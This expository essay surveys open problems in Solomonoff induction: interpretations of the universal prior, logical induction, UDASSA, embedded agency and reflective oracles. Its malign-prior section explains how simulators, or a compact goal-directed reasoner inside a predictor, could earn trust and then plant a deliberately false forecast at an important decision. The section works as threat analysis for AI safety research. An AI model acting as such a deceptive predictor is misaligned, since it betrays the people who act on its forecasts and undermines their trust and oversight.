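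Simplicity does affect how quickly a predictor learns, since a hypothesis with weight $w$ can add up to $\log_2(1/w)$ bits to the predictor's total loss. Using the standard weights is therefore a bet that the world has a short description in the chosen language. The bet may be good, but the convergence theorem doesn't show that. Sterkenburg adds that *any* computable forecaster counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't favour one method over another. He thinks it is more useful to examine which assumptions about the data a learning method relies on, and when those assumptions are appropriate.

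### An ideal, or a pool of forecasters?

Dai next asked whether the universal prior is the true starting point of reason or just works well enough as a stand-in for any rational agent. On the first view, a program's weight is a degree of belief that it produces our observations. On the second, each program makes forecasts, and its weight determines how much it influences a joint forecast.

Sterkenburg shows that the mathematics is the same. Suppose two forecasters have equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 90% and the other 30%. Their pooled forecast is the average, 60%. If it rains, we multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to rain, then rescale the weights to sum to 1, which gives 3/4 and 1/4. This is Bayes' rule, but neither forecaster has to be a true description of the weather. Sterkenburg compares the idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's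 defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that induction might fail, and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

The pool view fits the log-loss bound better, because the bound holds whatever the source of the data. But the pool view doesn't determine which machine to use. The bound still holds if the Bigfoot forecaster starts with half the total weight, and the pool's predictions then recover only after the empty room is observed.

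The first view needs an account of what the degrees of belief are about. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and lists four interpretations he had considered or held.

| Which possible worlds are real? | What a weight measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief that it is this one | Which world is real seems arbitrary, and most possible worlds have no life |
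| All | Belief that one is in this world | Before any observation no world seems likelier than another, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All, but some more than others | How real this world is | The degrees seem arbitrary, and we know nothing about what sets them |
| All | How much one cares about this world | This seems arbitrary too, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

Arbitrariness is the main problem for every interpretation in the table. A prior is supposed to express total ignorance, but anyone who inspects a universal prior can find out which machine it uses, and Dai asks where that information came from. Evolution could have put useful information into our genes. But if evolution resembles Bayesian learning, it also needs a prior, and the same question applies to that prior. Dai leaned towards the fourth interpretation because arbitrariness is less of a problem for it than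 for the others.

A commenter objected that if weights are a matter of caring, we could just as well care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The reply in the thread was that people don't have such preferences. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple worlds. This answers the objection that the view permits wishful thinking in practice. It doesn't explain why caring more about simple worlds would be correct, and on the fourth interpretation it doesn't have to be. A commenter on Matolcsi's post rejected the word "caring", arguing that we expect the sun to rise because we accept certain norms of reasoning, which can be subjective without being preferences.

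Matolcsi goes further than Dai and argues that probability is the wrong concept for some questions. He rejects a definition based on a formal prior, partly because of the Bigfoot machine, and then tries defining probability by betting odds. But if someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if there is no hyperinflation and winning ten dollars if there is, this doesn't show that they give hyperinflation a probability near 10%, because ten dollars would be worth very little under hyperinflation.

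Betting pieces of chocolate avoids that problem but creates another, which he illustrates with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory after each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting it with a fixed probability $p$. The $p$ that makes her indifferent is supposed to be her probability of heads. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much to her as one, $p$ is 1/3. If they are worth no more than one, $p$ is about 0.382. The probability found this way therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

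Matolcsi's best candidate is a bet whose prize is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. This works for questions about rain and hyperinflation, but not for whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. He keeps probabilities for ordinary questions, and for questions where the bet fails, he asks which of two actions leads to a better world.

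Several commenters thought that his examples count against particular definitions but not against probability itself. One warned that bets bring in utilities, which add further confusion. A more serious difficulty is that choosing between actions still requires weights on the possible worlds. Matolcsi acknowledges that he needs a method for comparing an action's consequences across infinitely many possible worlds, and he leaves it to later posts. Asking about actions can make a question clearer, but someone choosing whether to enter the next room still has to decide how much weight to give the Bigfoot worlds.

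### Uncertainty about mathematics

Another comment on Matolcsi's post raises a different problem, logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows. Suppose the data so far are the first thousand binary digits of π, and someone who can't calculate the next digit gives it a 50% chance of being 1. The Solomonoff predictor would be almost certain of the digit, but the person's 50% seems reasonable. Standard probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of a belief to be certain of everything that logically follows from it.

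Dai needed a theory of logical uncertainty for his set-theoretic prior, because nobody can tell whether the description that mentions the continuum hypothesis adds weight to 0 or to 1. In the 2012 comments he compared this to the difficulty of using the ordinary universal prior, whose values are also mathematical facts that we can't fully work out, and he suspected that one solution might cover both. His optimism came from considering P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even if no accepted axioms could settle it, people would still have to decide whether to look for a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical formulas. If they can make that decision in a principled way, the same method might work for the continuum hypothesis.

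*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents the best-known theory of this kind, which treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each day a computer program, the logical inductor, sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences, and a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The traders are all the strategies that a program can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and whose trades vary continuously with the prices.

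A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that fits the basic rules of logic and the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits. Suppose a sentence costs 0.40 and its negation costs 0.50 every day. A trader who buys one share of each pays 0.90 and is sure to get 1, so doing this daily would bring unlimited profit without risk. In a logical inductor, the sum of the two prices must therefore approach 1.

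The same reasoning shows that if a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 at the pace of the list, even if each proof takes far longer to find. It also shows that if the sentences state that ever more distant decimal digits of π are 7, and no fast trader can find a pattern in those digits, their prices approach 0.1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. Their algorithm lists all the traders, limits the losses of each, and combines them into one large trader, giving smaller shares to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing that day. Such prices always exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, but unlike Solomonoff induction, it can run on a real computer.

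Like the universal prior, the construction combines every competitor in a class and gives each a positive share. If an infinite sequence of symbols that the axioms leave unconstrained is used to represent unknown bits, the market's limiting prices define a probability distribution over sequences of these bits. This distribution dominates the universal prior, but the universal prior does not dominate it, so in this sense the limit is a strictly broader prior. Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, because the limit isn't computable, although the prices on any given day are.

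This gives Dai part of what he wanted, a principled way to have and improve beliefs about unproved mathematics. But the standard axioms leave the continuum hypothesis open, so its price in a market based on them converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. That value depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, much as the universal prior depends on its reference machine. The market also doesn't determine which way Dai's description really counts.

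There is a similar gap between what is true and what is provable about the values of the universal prior. If $M(x)$ is greater than some fraction, we can eventually prove it by approximating $M(x)$ from below. But for any given set of sound axioms, some true statements that $M(x)$ is *at most* a certain fraction have no proof, since otherwise a computer could calculate $M(x)$.

The price of P = NP approaches 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it, but nobody knows how long that would take. The criterion also concerns only the long run. Replacing a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers yields another logical inductor, so the definition doesn't constrain the price of P = NP on the day someone has to decide whether to look for a fast 3-SAT algorithm.

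## Observers, simulations and reasoners inside the world

The last two questions in Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* are how a theory about strings of symbols applies to people's experiences, and what it implies about a creator or the Simulation Argument. The questions are related because the second depends on how a program gets from a whole world to what one observer sees.

Some commenters thought the first question was trivial. One wrote that bits can represent any input, so qualia (the felt qualities of experience) are irrelevant. Another suggested that brains might be analogue, and someone replied that digital systems can approximate analogue ones to any precision. The second commenter, who had never needed more than 12 bits of precision in engineering, accepted this for machines but pointed out that Dai had asked about people. They did not discuss the harder problem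 of what to encode. The signals in an optic nerve and the states of all the neurons in a brain are different strings with different shortest programs, and the theory doesn't determine which of them, if any, counts as the experience.

### Laws and pointers

Suppose the string is the video from one camera. A program that simulates the whole universe computes far more than the video. To print the video, it also has to find the camera and read the right physical quantities in the right order. The instructions for this are the pointer, and the program's length is roughly

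$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{starting state}) + K(\text{pointer}),$$

where each part may reuse information from the parts before it. Choosing one of $N$ places takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so picking out one planet among $10^{24}$ takes about 80. The program then needs a rule for turning the physical state at that place into data. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which proposes a theory of induction for reasoners that are part of the world, calls this a bridge rule and suggests that it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

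A world with simpler laws can therefore lose to one with more complex laws. In this invented example, both programs print the same video.

| World | Laws and starting state | Pointer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast, with few landmarks | 300 bits | 400 bits | 700 bits |
| Smaller, with clear landmarks | 350 bits | 250 bits | 600 bits |

The vast world is $2^{50}$ times as likely if we count only the laws and starting state, but the smaller world is $2^{100}$ times as likely once we include the pointers. Even if the vast world contained $2^{60}$ copies of the camera, each with its own 400-bit pointer, their combined weight would be $2^{-640}$, and the smaller world would still be more likely.

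One commenter, an applied mathematician who had programmed physical laws, predicted that Solomonoff induction would reject relativity. Worlds with absolute space, like a three-dimensional version of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule), seemed to need much less code. Dai asked whether this was still true once we account for our observations, and whether the intuition came from programs that have to run fast on existing computers. The commenter admitted that nobody can rule out a very short program for real physics, and suggested that it might take more code to locate minds in less efficient worlds.

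On the question of a creator, another commenter argued that writing a human-like mind into the basic laws would make them extremely complex. Someone replied that nobody can inspect the universal prior, and that explanations involving minds have often worked well. The complexity argument is convincing for a god who is part of the laws, at least on the machines mathematicians normally use. It doesn't apply to a creator who evolved in a simple world and then built ours, because a program for that world needn't describe the creator separately.

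The same commenter held that Solomonoff induction has no bearing on simulations unless the simulators interfere. A faithful simulation and the original produce the same data, so no observation changes their relative weights, which depend on the lengths of their programs. But those weights affect the forecast if some simulators are going to interfere later.

### UDASSA

Dai had proposed an earlier answer to the question about experiences on everything-list in the late 1990s. It became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The wiki page *UDASSA* describes taking a snapshot of a brain at one moment and encoding it as a string of bits in some standard format. The string's weight under the universal prior is the measure of that observer-moment, meaning how likely one is to experience it. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption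 software PGP, called the position UD+ASSA and defended it on the list. Christiano reinvented the idea in 2011, then credited Dai after learning of the earlier version.

UDASSA can handle an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of the same person, where nobody can divide belief equally among the copies. If the pointer to copy number $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, that copy's weight is proportional to $1/n^2$. The millionth copy then has a trillionth of the first copy's weight, and the weights have a finite sum.

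The drawback is that location affects everyone's weight. If one person's pointer is ten bits shorter than another's because a landmark is nearby, that person has about a thousand times the measure, although neither feels more real. In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007), participants discussed a giant arrow that makes someone easier to find. Dai, who had given up the theory by then, answered that the theory perhaps implies one should prefer to have such an arrow, but not that one should spend resources on building it. He added that it wasn't clear how much the arrow would help.

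It's also hard to work out what UDASSA implies, so confident claims about it are mostly guesses. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, if all three wakings (one for heads, two for tails) have pointers of equal length, the probability of heads is 1/3. But if one bit specifies the coin and tails needs a second bit for the day, heads has weight 1/2 and each tails waking has 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Nobody knows which kind of pointer the shortest programs use. Those programs may not even separate into laws and a pointer, since a program could reuse the bits that describe its laws as the coordinates of a place.

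Dai (2007) raises a different objection in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*. He imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer. The scientist throws a ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of you. All copies are identical, and each must guess whether the die landed on 0. If the guess is right, the scientist will support your family. Nine of the ten outcomes contain one copy of you and the tenth contains 91, so counting copies equally gives a probability of 91/100 that the die landed on 0. Dai would still guess that it didn't, because that guess would get the family supported in nine outcomes out of ten.

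Finney agreed with the choice but thought it showed only that people sometimes have good reason to ignore a subjective probability. Dai asked why, in that case, anyone should calculate it. Another participant noted that the case depends on copying the player but not the family, and that a selfish reward would change it. Dai later reposted the messages in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, where a commenter raised another problem. If specifying one of the 91 copies takes about $\log_2 91$ extra bits, the copies together weigh only as much as one uncopied person, and the probability of a 0 returns to 10%. The example is therefore an objection to counting all copies equally, but the universal prior may not count them that way.

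In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) added the objections about the choice of machine and uncomputable worlds. He concluded that decisions depend on the weights of the outcomes one cares about, not on the weight of one's own observer-moment, and that these outcome weights can be subjective. He replaced UDASSA with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the best results across all possible worlds without first estimating which world it is in.

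### How simulators could use the prior

In the 2012 post, Dai asked what Solomonoff induction implies about simulations, but he didn't argue that simulators could manipulate its predictions. Christiano made this malign prior argument in a 2016 blog post. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, attributes it to that post and doesn't mention Dai's list. Christiano has acknowledged Dai's influence on his work on UDASSA, but there is no sign that the 2016 argument came from the 2012 question.

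*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where the argument would matter. People give sensor data to the predictor and ask it what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They then act on the prediction without waiting for the year to pass.

The shortest program that predicts the person may be indirect. Xu gives the example of a programming language that ignores any character not repeated ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to write the four-letter command that runs ordinary code, which takes 40 characters, and then put an ordinary program in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program for the sealed room might simulate a different world whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours.

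The argument first needs simple worlds that contain agents. Xu estimates that specifying such a world could take about 16 bytes, including 4 for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight box, and 2 for which cell to read and when. This is a guess, since nobody has found a pattern this small that leads to intelligent life, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He compares this with the information in the predictor's data, which he puts at a megabyte or more. That comparison is too favorable to the argument, because the honest program simulates our physics and uses a pointer to locate the data instead of listing it. The description of the agents' world should be compared with the length of that program.

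If the agents discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their world has a noticeable weight in the universal prior, and that they can influence other worlds by controlling what a program simulating theirs would output. They then study which civilisations use the prior for important decisions, and write the data those civilisations have seen into places that a simple program is likely to read.

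The agents have an advantage because they can ignore most of reality. The honest program's pointer has to pick out one sensor from everything in our world, while the agents write data only for places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision, on a reference machine that favours the agents' world. Xu guesses that focusing on suitable machines gives the agents an advantage of a factor of a million to a billion, and that focusing on important decisions adds another factor of a thousand. Together these would save about 30 to 40 bits.

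Suppose the honest program is 600 bits long, like the smaller world in the table. The agents' world takes 320 bits, the rule for reading their output takes 60, and picking out our sensor from all those they imitate takes 150, for a total of 530. Both programs fit the data so far, but the agents' program has $2^{70}$ times the weight. When the important question comes, the agents write whatever answer suits them, and the predictor gives that answer a probability close to 1.

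The log-loss bound doesn't prevent this. It allows the predictor to lose up to 600 bits more than the honest program, and this one false forecast adds only about 70 bits of loss. Observing the real answer would eliminate the agents' program, but by then people will have acted on the forecast.

To the objection that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then falsely must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, Xu replies that the program contains only the simple laws of a world, and the agents who evolve there work out the plan to deceive. Others expect agents with opposing aims to cancel each other out, but the simplest world may outweigh the rest. If instead a hundred worlds had equal weight, the agents in each could decide to act with a probability of 1%, so that they would seldom interfere with one another.

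### Could the agents know enough?

About five years after his original post, Christiano retold the argument from the agents' side in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In the story, our descendants discover that physics is a Turing machine with only 22 states, which makes them suspect that they exist inside someone's universal prior. They spend a billion billion years studying the civilisations that might be using it, then build structures that various output rules might read. Even if they make this attempt with a probability of only 1%, their world loses less than 7 bits of weight.

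A critic objected that the agents can't find out which output rule applies to their world, because the rule has no effect on anything they can observe. In the critic's example, a machine has 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ possible rules, so a guess has about a $2^{-127}$ chance of being right, and more intelligence doesn't improve it. Christiano answered that the honest program needs a complicated output rule too. If physics were the Game of Life, reading a hard drive on Earth would require a long description of a moving, irregular pattern of cells. The agents can make their signals easy to find and use many channels at once. The critic is right that the agents can't learn the rule, but the more important question is whether simple rules are more likely to read a deliberate signal than one particular sensor. Christiano has the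 stronger argument on that question, although nobody has calculated either probability.

Another objection is that the universal prior is uncomputable. The agents live inside a program, so they can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can simulate only people who use a computable approximation, and a practical approximation would probably favour programs that run fast. A program that simulates a whole universe until its inhabitants evolve is extremely slow. The agents might therefore influence the true prior, which no one they can study uses, but have very little influence over the approximations people use.

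Defenders reply that the agents only need good guesses. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess what will make officials trust an expert, without building a copy of the government. Partial knowledge can therefore be enough for some influence, but the agents' problem is harder than the expert's because the approximate prior would itself contain agents trying to predict approximate priors. Small errors could build up through these levels, and no one has worked out whether they do.

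Limiting running time doesn't clearly solve the problem for people either. A comment on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) proposes a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. This predictor keeps a version of the log-loss bound for every forecaster within those limits. But the limits would also exclude the honest program, which simulates our universe exactly. The best remaining program might be a compact reasoner with goals of its own, which could predict well for years before making one deliberately false prediction.

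### Is the predictor making a mistake?

In a November 2024 post from the LessWrong list *Malign Prior Arguments*, Matolcsi calls the malign prior argument a special case of a simpler argument about simulations. Matolcsi argues that if powerful civilisations run many simulations of people who are about to make important decisions, anyone facing such a decision has reason to suspect they are in a simulation, whether or not they use the universal prior.

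One possible response, similar to Dai's choice in the die example, is for an agent that knows what it values to act as if it were outside the simulation, because its unsimulated copies have far more influence on the world. But this may not help an AI that still has to learn its values from data, since the simulators could alter that data.

Wyeth originally dismissed the malign prior argument on the related ground that if the best available reasoning implies we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it, and no one is being tricked. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Dai imagined that the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state, and contains a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet. A program for one reconstruction would differ from the program for the original only in its starting state and pointer, so the two should be about the same length.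 Dai concluded that the reconstructions together would far outweigh the original. A commenter denied that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. This is the same disagreement as the one about the 91 copies, and it also depends on how the shortest pointers work.

Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Its data could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so a program that models our world without simulators needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a reasoner. People can take this for granted, because anything that makes inferences about our world is part of it and needs some physical machinery. The simulators' program already implies most of this specification, because simulators are interested only in decision-makers. Wyeth compares the resulting inference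 to "I think, therefore God exists".

This is a good reason to think that the predictor would give simulators more weight than we should. How much more depends on whether the saved bits outnumber the bits needed to describe the simulators' world. Wyeth lists several other requirements. Intelligent life has to evolve in that world fairly early, because specifying a very late time can take many bits, and it has to care a great deal about other universes. Interventions would also have to become rarer over time, since only a few moments have short descriptions, and the predictor would learn from each one that failed to happen. Dai had suggested that simulators could get around this by stopping each altered simulation and starting a new one from the current, unaltered state. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

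A review posted below Xu's essay expresses more concern. It argues that the danger affects any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations of its own observations and treats itself as separate from the world. It adds that a robust defence probably has to remove that separation.

### A reasoner that is part of its world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe this separation in *Embedded Agency* (2018). Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can, in principle, have a complete model of it in their head. A robot in the real world is made of the same material as its surroundings and is much smaller than the world it has to understand. Solomonoff's predictor is like the player. It runs every program, including those that simulate entire universes, so it is bigger than any world it considers. It is also uncomputable, so none of the computable worlds it considers can contain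 it.

This causes trouble when forecasts affect the data. Suppose a city publishes the predictor's forecast of whether a road will be congested, and drivers avoid the road whenever the forecast says congestion is more likely than not. The traffic then depends on the predictor's output, which no hypothesis can compute. The log-loss bound still holds, but the convergence theorem no longer applies because it assumes a computable source.

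Forecasts can go wrong when the truth isn't among the hypotheses. For example, a forecaster tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the forecaster gives odds of about 58 to 1 that the coin favours heads whenever there have been ten more heads than tails. With enough tosses, the forecaster will become just as sure that the coin favours tails, and will keep switching between the two forever.

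Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, solve part of this problem. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program prints 1 with a probability above some threshold. The program can toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability exactly equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

The random answers avoid the paradox that rules out an ordinary oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with probability above one half, then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly at the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. A fixed-point theorem shows that one oracle can meet these conditions for all programs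 at once.

A predictor with a reflective oracle can consider every program that uses this oracle, including itself. Two such predictors can therefore include each other among their hypotheses. If the drivers get the congestion forecast through the same oracle, they can behave randomly, and the probability of congestion can settle at one half.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents using one still need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. The conditions that define a reflective oracle also don't determine a unique one. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1, then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if the answer is no. The oracle could always answer yes or always answer no, and it would be correct either way. The predictor also still receives a string from outside,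 so its hypotheses still need pointers.

One objection to the malign prior argument is that the inhabitants of a computable world can't compute the universal prior. Reflective oracles weaken this objection, because if the hypotheses include worlds with a reflective oracle, agents in those worlds could compute exactly what a predictor with the same oracle would forecast.
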